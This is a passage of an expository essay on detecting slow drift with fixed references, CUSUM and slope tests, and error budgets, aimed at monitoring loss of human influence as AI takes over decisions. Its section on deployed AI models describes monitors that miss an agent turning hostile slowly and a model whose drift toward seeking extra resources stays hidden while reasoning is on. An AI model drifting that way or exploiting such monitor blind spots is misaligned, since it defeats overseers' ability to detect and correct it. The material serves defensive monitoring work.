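US share trading has a safeguard with an even shorter reference period. The LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan, which covers single stocks and operates alongside the market-wide circuit breaker, blocks trades outside a band around a reference price. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The reference is the mean price over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new value would differ from the current one by at least 1 percent.

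If a large stock falls steadily by 0.5 percent a minute, the five-minute mean is about 2.5 minutes out of date and so is 1.25 percent above the current price. The rules on updating the reference price can add a little over 1 percent to that gap. The stock therefore stays well within its 5 percent band, and after an hour it has lost 26 percent of its value without triggering a trading pause.

The plan is meant to stop sudden jumps and mistaken trades, and it triggers often. In the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the exchanges counted 10,763 pauses in 2025 and saw no need to adjust the bands. But the number of pauses can't show how many slow falls the rule let through.

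### Shifting baselines

People also update their idea of normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state and measured losses from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* found the same pattern among fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast. Of the older men who fished with nets from the beach, 73 percent recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Young spearfishermen likewise didn't mention several snappers and groupers that older fishermen considered depleted. As the prized species declined, the fishermen turned to others, including some they had once used only as bait, so the total weight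 of fish landed could have stayed level.

Old fishermen's memories may exaggerate past abundance, so they are a poor substitute for written records. But their case shows that without records, the reference lasts only as long as the people who remember it. Suppose an office loses 2 percent of some capability every year, and its staff, who arrived four years ago on average, compare the present with when they started. They will perceive a loss of about 8 percent. After 20 years the true loss is 33 percent, but if turnover has stayed the same, staff will still perceive a loss of about 8 percent.

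### Keeping two references

The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed reference as well as the adaptive one. The adaptive reference detects sudden trouble, and the fixed one shows the total drift.

The US Congress adopted this remedy for the cost of weapons programmes. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Department of Defense must report to Congress when the cost per unit rises too far above a baseline estimate. The first threshold used to be 15 percent above the current baseline, which the department could revise. The Department of Defense explains that programmes could avoid a report by setting a new baseline shortly before they reached 15 percent. Congress therefore added a second test against the original baseline in a law for the 2006 budget year.

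| | Above current baseline | Above original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

These thresholds come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. Suppose a programme's unit cost rises by 14 percent, the department sets a new baseline, and the cycle keeps repeating. The old rule would never have required a report. Under the new one, total growth is 29.96 percent after two rounds, just short of a significant breach, but it reaches 48 percent after the third and 69 percent after the fourth. The department can still revise the current baseline for good reasons, but the second test keeps the revision from erasing the earlier growth.

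A fixed reference goes out of date, as the exchanges found when they designed price bands for the new overnight session, which will use fixed references. The lower limit will be 20 percent below a stock's closing price or its last price before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit will be 20 percent above whichever is higher. If both prices were $50, a stock falling 0.5 percent a minute would reach the lower limit in about 45 minutes, whereas the daytime rule would let it fall all day.

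But companies often publish important news after the close, and the closing price can then be a poor guide to what the stock is worth. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed on behalf of all the exchanges, gives this risk of a stale price as the reason for using two references. The bands also end at 4 a.m., so that prices can respond freely to announcements companies make before the market opens. The exchanges regard the fixed bands as temporary and expect to propose sliding ones once they have data on overnight trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the first phase as a measured first step. Returning to sliding bands is reasonable for prices, which ought to move with the news, but it would be a poor model for measuring human influence, where the aim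 is to find out how much has changed since the start.

A mistake in a fixed reference also affects every later comparison. If the days vary independently, a reference averaged over ten days has a typical random error of σ/√10, or 0.32σ. A year's average reduces that to about 0.05σ and covers every season, so later readings can be compared with the same month of the reference year. An agency planning to hand decisions to AI should therefore start recording well before the handover. It should also keep the definitions and a sample of the original cases so that someone can repeat the measurement years later.

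Finally, a fixed reference will reveal many harmless changes, such as work moving between departments, services growing, and software improving. Somebody has to judge which changes matter, which takes time the adaptive baseline would have saved.

### A gap before the test period

Disease surveillance has a different remedy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS, to detect outbreaks from counts of patients when there is little past data. Its simplest version, C1, compares today's count with the mean of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations higher. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formula as

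C1 = (today's count − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

In an outbreak that builds over several days, the first cases raise the baseline and make later ones look less unusual. C2 therefore leaves out the two days just before the current one and uses days 3 to 9 before it as the baseline. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls the two omitted days a guard band. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* describes how health researchers in Beijing applied both versions to influenza data.

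A guard band of *g* days makes the baseline *g* days older, so under a steady trend

gap = *c*[(*w* + 1)/2 + *g*]

The gap is 4*c* for C1 and 6*c* for C2. C2's larger gap helps when an outbreak grows quickly, but at 0.02σ a day it is only 0.12σ, compared with 0.08σ for C1.

C1 and C2 also recalculate the standard deviation. If counts rise in a perfectly straight line long enough to fill the baseline, C1 settles at 1.85 and C2 at 2.78, whatever the slope, and neither reaches 3. A third version, C3, adds up the amounts by which C2 has exceeded 1 over three days and raises an alarm when the total passes 2. It would reach 5.3 on the same line. But when a real drift is much smaller than the daily variation, C3 has nearly the same weakness as C1 and C2. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* calls such methods "snapshot" models, because their seven-day baselines assume a fairly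 stable background.

A much longer guard is more useful for detecting slow change. Comparing each reading with the same day a year earlier removes most seasonal effects and gives the drift 365 days to accumulate.

| Reference | Gap under a drift of *c* a day | At 0.02σ a day |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 7 days (C1) | 4*c* | 0.08σ |
| Days 3 to 9 before (C2) | 6*c* | 0.12σ |
| Previous 10 days | 5.5*c* | 0.11σ |
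| Previous 14 days | 7.5*c* | 0.15σ |
| Same day a year earlier | 365*c* | 7.3σ |
| Fixed reference, after 1 year | 365*c* | 7.3σ |
| Fixed reference, after 5 years | 1,825*c* | 36.5σ |

The year-old reference still moves, so if the drift were ten times slower, the comparison would show a gap of only 0.73σ every year and never the total drift. With a long guard, the alarm also takes longer to adjust to legitimate change. If an office reorganises its work in March, the comparison will look abnormal until the following March.

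### Changing the reference on the record

No reference can stay in use forever. An agency may take over new duties, discover an error in its old data or, as Anthropic did with its Economic Index, change how it collects a measure. It then has to change the reference, and it should keep a record of the change.

The software makes it easy to reset the baseline. Microsoft's alerts have an "Ignore data before" setting, which discards everything earlier than a chosen date. Amazon's tool lets users exclude periods from training, and a post on the AWS operations blog explains that they can retrain a detector by deleting it and creating a new one. These functions are useful after an outage or a faulty installation, but a reset made to silence an annoying alarm looks the same on the screen as one made for a good reason. Someone who wanted to hide a change could also exploit a baseline that adapts or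 is easy to reset.

A log of each change should therefore give the old and new values, the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The approver should not be the manager of the department that the measure covers. If the definition of a measure has changed, the organisation can run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to see how they relate. Reports should also continue to show any change that happened before a reset. If the share of decisions made by people fell from 90 to 75 percent before the reset, later reports should show that 15-point loss as well as any movement from 75.

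The people who authorise a new reference need to see the total change since the original one. Approval alone doesn't keep drift visible, since NASA's waivers and Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals were approved too.

### When the limit moves

Even a well-kept reference doesn't show how close a system is to danger, because the limit can move too. In 1994, Alaska Airlines greased its planes' jackscrews at intervals 700 flight hours longer than the manufacturer recommended. By 1996, its intervals were 1,050 hours shorter than the recommendation, even though it was greasing the jackscrews less often, because the manufacturer's recommended interval had grown by more than the airline's own.

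The change in the margin, the distance between the present state and the limit, has two parts:

change in margin = change in limit − change in reading

For Alaska, the limit rose by 2,700 hours and the interval by 950, so the margin grew by 1,750 hours. The margin grew only because the limit was raised, but a report that gave only the margin would have shown safety improving in 1996.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, built a monitor that keeps these two parts separate. The study makes Jens Rasmussen's idea of drift toward a safety boundary measurable in running software. Its main example is the retry. When one program's request to another fails, the first can try again, which often works but adds to the load, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries.

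Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration application, each divided into 19 ten-second periods. During the runs, scripted faults made requests fail, the maximum number of attempts rose from two to three, some of the limits changed, and software components split, merged or were replaced. Across the runs, 667 requests succeeded on the third attempt. Each was a small local success that also added work, as in Rasmussen's account.

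Two of the runs reached the same point, with 100 first attempts and 20 retries. Retries made up 16.7 percent of attempts, against a limit of 50 percent. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, so the current level alone did not show whether the system was recovering or deteriorating. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20 percent for the second run, which cut the margin from 33.3 to 3.3 percentage points although the software's behavior had not changed. Across all eight runs, the monitor reassessed compliance 13 times when only the limit had changed, and in five of those cases the new limit changed whether the system complied.

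The study also compared three versions of the monitor on 362 assessments each. One kept the original list of components. It could make only 129 assessments, got 80 of them completely right, and was wrong 48 times about whether the system was within its limit. The other two tracked which new components had taken over the work of the old ones. Each made 304 assessments, got all of them right, and reported the other 58 as unavailable, which is better than assuming that missing data means nothing has changed.

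This result qualifies the advice to keep a reference fixed. The recorded state should stay the same, but somebody has to keep updating the record of how its parts correspond to the current ones. If an agency splits its benefits office in two, comparing the new offices with the old one makes sense only if the record shows where each kind of decision went.

In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky ran 250 pairs of tests. In one test of each pair, processor time moved gradually between 11 components, and in the other the allocation stayed the same. The monitor kept the reference from each run and tested for change in two ways, one using the components' plain shares and the other using logarithms of the ratios between them. Both methods detected all 250 shifts. The logarithmic method was faster in 207 cases and slower in three, with an average lead of 50 seconds, but it gave false signals in nine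 of the unchanged runs, against six for plain shares. When a stricter threshold reduced that number to six, its lead was about 39 seconds.

The experiments show that the bookkeeping works on a small scale. They don't show how much a fixed reference improves on an adaptive one, because both methods in the second experiment used a fixed reference. The first eight runs lasted about three minutes each, and the limits were administrative choices with no established link to the point where the service would fail. Krasnovsky has yet to test whether engineers who receive these reports make better decisions.

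Reporting a requirement separately from performance against it needs no special software. Suppose an agency requires people to review at least 60 percent of its cases, and they review 70 percent. Some years later it requires 40 percent, and they review 50 percent. The margin is ten percentage points in both years, so a compliance report would show no change. A report that listed the requirement and the review rate separately would show that both had fallen by 20 points.

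## Testing for a slow trend

Comparing a measurement with a fixed reference shows how far it has moved. But measurements also vary at random, so someone has to judge whether the difference reflects a real change. Statistical methods for making this judgment while data are still arriving are called sequential change detection. Much of the theory deals with sudden changes, such as a machine slipping out of adjustment. The results for slow drift are more encouraging than one might expect, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for social and economic data.

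### False alarms against delay

Raising the threshold of such a test lengthens both the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm, and the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a real change and the alarm.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with simulated readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The change is too small to see in a plot of the data. A test that adds up evidence, with its threshold set at 2, detected it after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at the 112th reading. This was a single, lucky run, and a shift this small usually takes a few times longer to detect. Sixty readings take two months if they are collected daily, or one second if they are collected 60 times a second.

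The simplest test is the single-point control chart, also called the Shewhart chart. It sets off an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations (3σ) above or below the reference. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, chance alone sets off an alarm about once in 370 readings. The chart takes two readings on average to catch a jump of 3σ, but 155 to catch one of 0.5σ. Because it tests each reading separately, even twenty slightly high readings in a row don't set off an alarm.

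### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Let *y* be the distance of a reading above the reference, in standard deviations. After each reading,

new total = max(0, old total + *y* − *k*)

The allowance *k* is usually half the shift one wants to detect. Subtracting it each time pulls the total back toward zero when the readings vary only by chance. The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of low readings could offset a later rise and hide it. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit *h*. A second total, with the sign of *y* reversed, is used to detect a fall.

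A textbook chapter on quality control, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through 15 readings with a reference of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the true average is about 56.5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the upper total develops like this:

| Reading | Value | *y* | Upper total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 + 0.50 − 0.5 = 0.14 |
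| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 = 2.98 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 = 4.34 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.5 = 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 = 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at the 12th reading, the fifth after the change. All 15 readings lie between 35 and 65, so a single-point chart would not have raised an alarm.

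The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, does much the same thing with exponential smoothing. An EWMA chart keeps the reference at 50 and smooths only the current readings, whereas some adaptive baselines use the smoothing to move the reference. With λ = 0.2, the average moves a fifth of the way toward each new reading, so the example's first reading of 40.2 pulls it from 50 down to 48.04.

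An average varies less than a single reading, so its limits can be narrower. Once the chart has been running for a while, the limits lie *L*σ√(λ/(2 − λ)) above and below the reference. With *L* = 2.938, the limits in the example are 4.9 above and below 50, and the average passes the upper limit at the 10th reading.

The chapter also gives the average number of readings each chart needs before it sounds an alarm:

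| Shift in the average | Single-point | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Both cumulative charts detect a small shift in about a quarter of the time the single-point chart takes, and they give fewer false alarms. They are slightly slower to detect large shifts, so quality engineers often run a single-point chart alongside a CUSUM.

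### The cube-root law

These figures are for a sudden shift that then stays the same size. A drift starts smaller but keeps growing, which changes the arithmetic.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a reading would be under two explanations, here "the average is drifting" and "nothing has changed". The logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence for drift, and the evidence from independent readings adds up. Let the average rise by *c* per reading, so that the *i*-th reading *x* after the start has an average *ci* above the reference μ. If the noise follows a bell curve, that reading contributes

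[*ci*(*x* − μ) − *c*²*i*²/2] / σ²

When the drift is real, *x* − μ is *ci* on average, so the expected contribution is *c*²*i*²/(2σ²). The tenth reading is therefore worth a hundred times as much as the first. The squares from 1 to *n* add up to roughly *n*³/3, which gives

expected evidence after *n* readings ≈ *c*²*n*³/(6σ²)

If the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches a threshold *b*, the delay is about

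*n* ≈ (6*b*σ²/*c*²)^(1/3)

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, prove a more general version of this formula for many series at once. The threshold, *b*, also controls how often false alarms occur. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, show that if the tester fixes the slope in advance, the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least *e*^*b*. With *b* = 7, that is about 1,097 readings, or three years of daily data.

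| Drift per reading | Delay with *b* = 7 | Distance moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | about 16 readings | 1.6σ |
| 0.02σ | about 47 readings | 0.9σ |
| 0.01σ | about 75 readings | 0.75σ |

A drift ten times slower takes 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as long to find, but by then it has moved less than half as far as the faster drift had when it was found. A slow drift therefore need not do more damage than a fast one before the alarm.

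The middle row shows a drift of 0.02σ a day, which an alarm with a ten-day baseline almost never detects. Comparing single readings with a fixed reference would detect it within about 60 days. The slope test takes 47 days and gives at most about a third as many false alarms. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using a fixed reference, and the slope test adds a smaller but useful amount.

These first-order approximations set the average evidence equal to the threshold and ignore random variation between runs, and they become accurate only as *b* grows large. In simulations by Cao and colleagues in which ten of 100 series drifted, the average delay was 54.15 readings at a drift of 0.01 and 12.74 at 0.09. The ratio of these delays is 4.25, compared with the law's prediction of 4.33.

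The law also gives a rough detection time for tests with planted errors. If an office plants 100 errors each quarter and its reviewers catch about 80 percent, the measured catch rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A decline of two points a year is 0.125σ per quarter, which takes about 14 quarters, or three and a half years, to detect with *b* = 7. By then the catch rate has fallen by seven points. Lowering *b* to 4.6 shortens the detection time by only about six months and allows roughly ten times as many false alarms. Planting 100 errors every month instead would shorten it by more than a year.

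### An unknown slope

In practice nobody knows the slope beforehand. The test therefore tries every possible starting point within a window of recent data and estimates the slope that fits best from each. If the drift started just before reading 1, the estimate is

ĉ = Σ *i*(*x*ᵢ − μ) / Σ *i*²

The test gives later readings more weight because a real drift would have moved them furthest. It then uses the starting point with the most evidence.

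With so many possible slopes and starting points, some will fit random noise well, so the threshold has to rise. To guarantee the same 1,097 readings for one series with a 200-reading window, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 50 instead of 7. Because the delay grows with the cube root of the threshold, this sevenfold increase less than doubles the delays, to about 31 readings at 0.1σ and 144 at 0.01σ. The formula is also very conservative. For 100 series and an average run length of 5,000, it gives a threshold of about 105, while simulations showed that about 46 was enough.

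The window has to be longer than the delay. With *b* = 7, a window of 50 readings can't contain enough evidence of any drift slower than about 0.018σ per reading. This limit is easy to overlook in software that keeps only recent data to save memory.

In the simulations, a test designed for sudden jumps detected drifts about as fast as one designed for slow trends, so an organisation that already runs a jump test needn't replace it to detect drifts sooner. But the jump test was much worse at estimating when the drift began. That date can matter as much as the alarm, because it helps people work out which decision started the drift.

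No cleverer statistic could do much better. Liang and colleagues prove a lower bound for all tests, in which *g*(*n*) is the expected evidence after *n* readings. If the average run length must be at least *A*, then for large *A* the worst-case average delay is at least about

*g*⁻¹(log *A*)

where *g*⁻¹ gives the number of readings needed to collect that much evidence. Their own example is exponential growth, as in a new wave of an epidemic. Putting in *g*(*n*) = *c*²*n*³/(6σ²) for a steady drift gives (6σ² log *A*/*c*²)^(1/3), which is the cube-root law again, with log *A* in place of *b*. A test that assumes the right slope therefore reaches the bound, to first order.

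The bound also shows why the drift has to continue. For a jump of fixed size *d*, the evidence grows only as *d*²*n*/(2σ²), so the delay is 2*b*σ²/*d*². A jump ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as long to detect. If a drift stops after moving 0.1σ, the constant shift that remains would take about 1,400 readings to detect with *b* = 7.

Cao and colleagues advise against differencing, which means testing the change from each reading to the next. Differencing may seem simpler because it turns a steady drift into a constant average change of *c*, but each difference contains the noise of two readings. Its variance is therefore 2σ², while its signal stays at *c* however far the series has moved. A standard test that treats the differences as independent gains only *c*²/(4σ²) from each. With a drift of 0.1σ per reading, it would need 2,800 differences to reach *b* = 7, compared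 with 16 readings for the slope test. When the researchers differenced data from an aircraft engine sensor, a clear upward trend almost disappeared.

### What the law leaves out

The cube-root law assumes that the reference is exactly right. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give the usual justification that the error is negligible with enough historical data, but many organisations don't have enough. A reference averaged over four readings is typically off by half a standard deviation. The CUSUM in the earlier table would respond to that error as it would to a real shift, and would give a false alarm after 38 readings on average instead of 465.

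Adding up evidence makes this worse because the same small error is added each time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested monitors for AI classifiers that screen for harmful content. One monitor tracked the share of low-confidence decisions, which was 6.1 percent in its setup data and 7.3 percent in later traffic without any drift. It sounded an alarm in all 90 drift-free runs.

A test can allow for an uncertain reference by estimating the starting level together with the slope. With *m* reference readings followed by *n* readings of drift, the expected evidence falls to about

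(*c*²/2σ²) × [*n*³/3 − *n*⁴/(4(*m* + *n*))]

A short reference adds more delay when the drift is slow. With ten reference readings and *b* = 7, the delay rises from 16 to about 20 readings at 0.1σ, and from 75 to about 110 at 0.01σ. The standard deviation is uncertain too, and underestimating it makes the limits too narrow. In the textbook's example with 100 reference readings, the EWMA limits had to be 15 percent wider to give 90 percent confidence of achieving the intended run length.

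Correlated noise is a bigger threat to the false-alarm rate. An unusually busy week at an office is often followed by another, so two high readings give the monitor less information than two independent ones would. If half of each random deviation carries over into the next reading, the variance of a long average is three times what it would be if the readings were independent. A tester who knows this can triple the threshold, which lengthens the delay by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44. If the threshold stays at *b* = 7, the guaranteed run length shrinks from *e*^7 to roughly *e*^(7/3), or from 1,097 readings to about 10. This calculation is rough, and the true run length would be longer, but the tester should still estimate the correlation before choosing a threshold.

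Changing how a measure is defined can imitate a drift or hide one. A drift of 0.01σ per reading has moved the average by 0.75σ by the time it becomes detectable. If a new way of counting then lowers every reading by 0.75σ, the evidence of drift stops accumulating. No statistical test could have determined whether the sharp drop in Anthropic's automation figures for businesses came from a new classification or from a change in what users did. Distinguishing the two requires data measured with both the old and new versions.

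Yearly data are slow to give a warning even if they are accurate. V-Dem's democracy scores are yearly, so a delay of 16 readings would mean 16 years. Monthly readings would reveal a drift of 0.01σ a month in about six years, while a single reading each year would take about 14. An annual average of 12 monthly readings would do almost as well as the monthly data, because it uses every reading. In general, taking independent readings *m* times as often divides the delay by the cube root of *m*, but the gain is smaller when readings taken close together are correlated.

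### When the series itself wanders

In all of these cases the noise is temporary, and the series returns to its underlying level. In many economic and political series, though, a recession, a new law or a change of government can shift the level itself, and later changes start from the new level. Statisticians call the simplest series of this kind a random walk.

If the series wanders by a typical amount *s* each year, then after *T* years it will typically have moved by *s*√*T* even without a trend. A trend of *c* a year will have moved it by *cT*. For the trend to stand out by *k* standard deviations, *cT* must be at least *ks*√*T*, so

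*T* = (*ks*/*c*)²

With *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, that takes 225 years at *k* = 3 and still takes 100 years at *k* = 2. If the same series had only independent noise of 1 a year around a known level, the cube-root law with *b* = 7 would give a detection time of about ten years.

A trend of 0.2 percentage points a year is close to the average fall in the US labour share. The yearly wandering of one point is an assumption made for the example. If it were right, establishing a steady trend of that size at three standard deviations would take a record more than twice as long as the official one.

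When a series is a random walk, measuring more often doesn't help, because the monthly changes add up to the same random yearly movement. A longer reference period doesn't help either, because the series has no stable level to estimate. Differencing, which was a mistake with temporary noise, is the right approach here because the yearly changes are independent.

Comparing readings one year apart with readings ten years apart, after removing the average yearly change, can help show which kind of noise a series has. If the noise is temporary, the typical difference is about the same over both gaps. In a random walk, the typical difference is √10, or about 3.2, times as large over ten years. Most real series probably fall in between, and a few decades of data may not be enough to settle it.

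Labour's share still fell. The fall may be a lasting trend or an accumulation of separate shocks, and it is hard to tell which from the data. The distinction matters for a forecast, but people can lose influence either way. The formula gives designers of monitoring systems a reason to prefer measures whose noise is independent from one measurement to the next, such as the catch rate for planted errors, over national totals.

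### Many series at once

An agency will usually track more than one indicator, and each can give a false alarm. With 20 independent indicators, each with an average run length of 1,097 readings, a false alarm will occur about every 55 readings. Raising *b* by log 20, or about 3, restores the original rate of one per 1,097 readings. This correction is worth making because raising the threshold from 7 to 10 lengthens the delay by only 13 percent.

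Testing the indicators together can also speed up detection. If ten independent series drift at the same rate, their combined evidence grows ten times as fast and the delay falls by more than half. But a tester rarely knows which ones will move. Cao and colleagues therefore guess the share *p* of series that a change would affect, and combine the evidence ℓ from each series as

Σ log(1 − *p* + *p* × *e*^ℓ)

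With *p* = 0.3, a series with strong evidence of drift, scored at 10, adds 8.8 to the total, while one with strong evidence against drift subtracts at most 0.36. A few drifting series can therefore raise the alarm without the others cancelling them out. The method still works fairly well when the guess for *p* is wrong. A version that updates the guess from the data cut the average detection delay from 54 to 39 readings for the slowest drift in the simulations.

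The researchers also tried their method on NASA's simulated aircraft engines, each with 21 sensors. They estimated when the wear began and how fast each sensor was drifting, and used this to predict the total life of 100 engines with an average error of about 10 percent. They could make these predictions because they already had data from 100 other engines that had run until they failed. No comparable set of failed institutions exists, so a slope test can't show how long a decline in human influence can safely continue.

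### Drift tests for deployed AI models

Companies that run AI models already use automatic tests for drift, mostly to check whether incoming data still resemble the original data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argued that monitors of health AI should use formal hypothesis tests, which have a stated rate of false alarms and a known chance of missing a change. It recommended these tests over models that continually update themselves, because a model that keeps changing is hard to audit. That position is sensible, but studies from 2026 show that such tests are hard to make reliable.

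Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run 52 times, has a 1 − 0.95^52 chance of at least one false alarm. For a weekly test, that is about a 93 percent chance within a year. The paper recommends a CUSUM or a similar cumulative method for gradual drift but doesn't develop one.

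*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five common detectors on 30 simulated days of data about adults' incomes, comparing each day's batch with a fixed reference. The population stability index, which companies use widely, sorts the data into ranges and measures how far the proportions have changed. With no drift, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. Much of this is because the usual alarm level is 0.2, and with ten ranges and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18.

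Singh then shifted the ages in the data gradually over ten days. The best of the five detectors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, flagged up to 90 percent of the days with drift, but only when the shift was large. Another detector had very few false alarms because it rarely raised any alarm, even for a shift of 20 years, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a detector works well. All five detectors also tested each day separately, so none could use the evidence that accumulates over several days, which the cube-root law depends on.

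A cumulative test tuned on one AI model may miss drift in another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. Of 18 conversations with a planned drift, it caught six with Llama-3 70B and one with Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns of the drift starting. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16 respectively, but it also raised false alarms in six and three of the 12 stable conversations. An organisation that replaces its AI model should therefore expect to set its thresholds again. The monitor's need for data also limited how early it could detect drift, because it could not raise an alarm until it had 40 turns and the first planned change came at turn 34.

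The assumption of independent readings is also doubtful for AI systems. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that users adapt to earlier answers and tool results feed into later answers. Xie recommends testing for changes in a score taken from whole interactions, such as how often people correct the system. The article argues for this without experiments, but the advice fits with how correlation distorts run lengths.

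A fixed reference also causes problems when the system is supposed to learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that asked one another questions, some of which had answers that changed over time. The researchers set a control chart's limits during an early period and kept them fixed. As the agents updated what they knew, the chart raised repeated false alarms. Limits that moved with recent data avoided most of these alarms but missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. For a monitor of human influence, a fixed chart's alarms are easier to accept, because somebody should be able to explain even a harmless change.

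Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, paid more attention to the measurement itself. A disposition here is a model's stable tendency, such as accepting shutdown or refusing harmful requests. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. He then trained two small open models on medical advice, increasing the share that was subtly harmful in steps from 0% to 100%. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI that judged the answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

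The drift was concentrated in a few tendencies, such as seeking extra resources, so a single overall score would have missed it. That is a good reason to test indicators separately as well as together. A test that is precise only to within a few points also can't detect a change of half a point per update, so testers should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

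One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, although measurements of its internal state had been shifting all along. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, which could make a drift that had built up unnoticed appear in the answers all at once.

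## Limiting total change and the speed of change

Testing for a slow trend can take years of data, and if a national statistic wanders up and down over time, the test can require more data than anyone will ever have. An organisation can also act without such a test by deciding in advance how much total change it will accept and stopping when the change reaches that limit, whatever the cause.

A cumulative budget limits total change, or total harm, since a fixed starting date. A rate limit caps how much may change within a given period. Suppose people make 90 percent of an agency's decisions. A rate limit of 2 percentage points a year would let that share fall to 70 percent in a decade without a violation. A budget of 10 points would stop the fall at 80 percent, but the agency could use all of it in one day, before anyone had seen the effects of the first one-point drop. With both rules in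 place, the share can't go below 80 percent and takes at least five years to get there.

Neither rule requires proof of a trend, but both depend on good measurement. Suppose an office allows the share of planted errors its reviewers catch to fall by no more than 10 percentage points, and tests this with 100 planted errors a quarter. If the true rate stays at 80 percent, the measured rate will still be more than 10 points too low in about 0.6 percent of quarters, purely by chance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false breach is 22 percent. Budgets work best for things an organisation can count exactly, such as the permissions it has granted.

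### Error budgets

Software engineers at Google use error budgets to decide how much unreliability to tolerate. They set a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding, and the remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) calculates that a service with a million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors.

The burn rate is the speed at which a service uses up its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. To set an alarm, engineers choose what share of the budget they are willing to lose before somebody looks:

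burn rate = share of budget × length of budget period / length of alarm window

A 30-day period has 720 hours, so losing 2 percent of the budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1, or 14.4. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends these starting values:

| Window | Share of budget used | Burn rate | Failure rate with a 99.9% target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page an engineer |
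| 6 hours | 5% | 6 | 0.6% | Page an engineer |
| 3 days | 10% | 1 | 0.1% | Open a ticket for a working day |

If the only alarm went off at a burn rate of 36 over an hour, a service could run at 35 and exhaust the month's budget in 20.5 hours without an alert. The three-day alarm catches most of the overspending that this faster alarm would miss.

Under Thurgood's sample policy, a team whose service has exceeded its error budget in the past four weeks stops releasing new software, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its reliability target. The policy restricts changes because they cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages.

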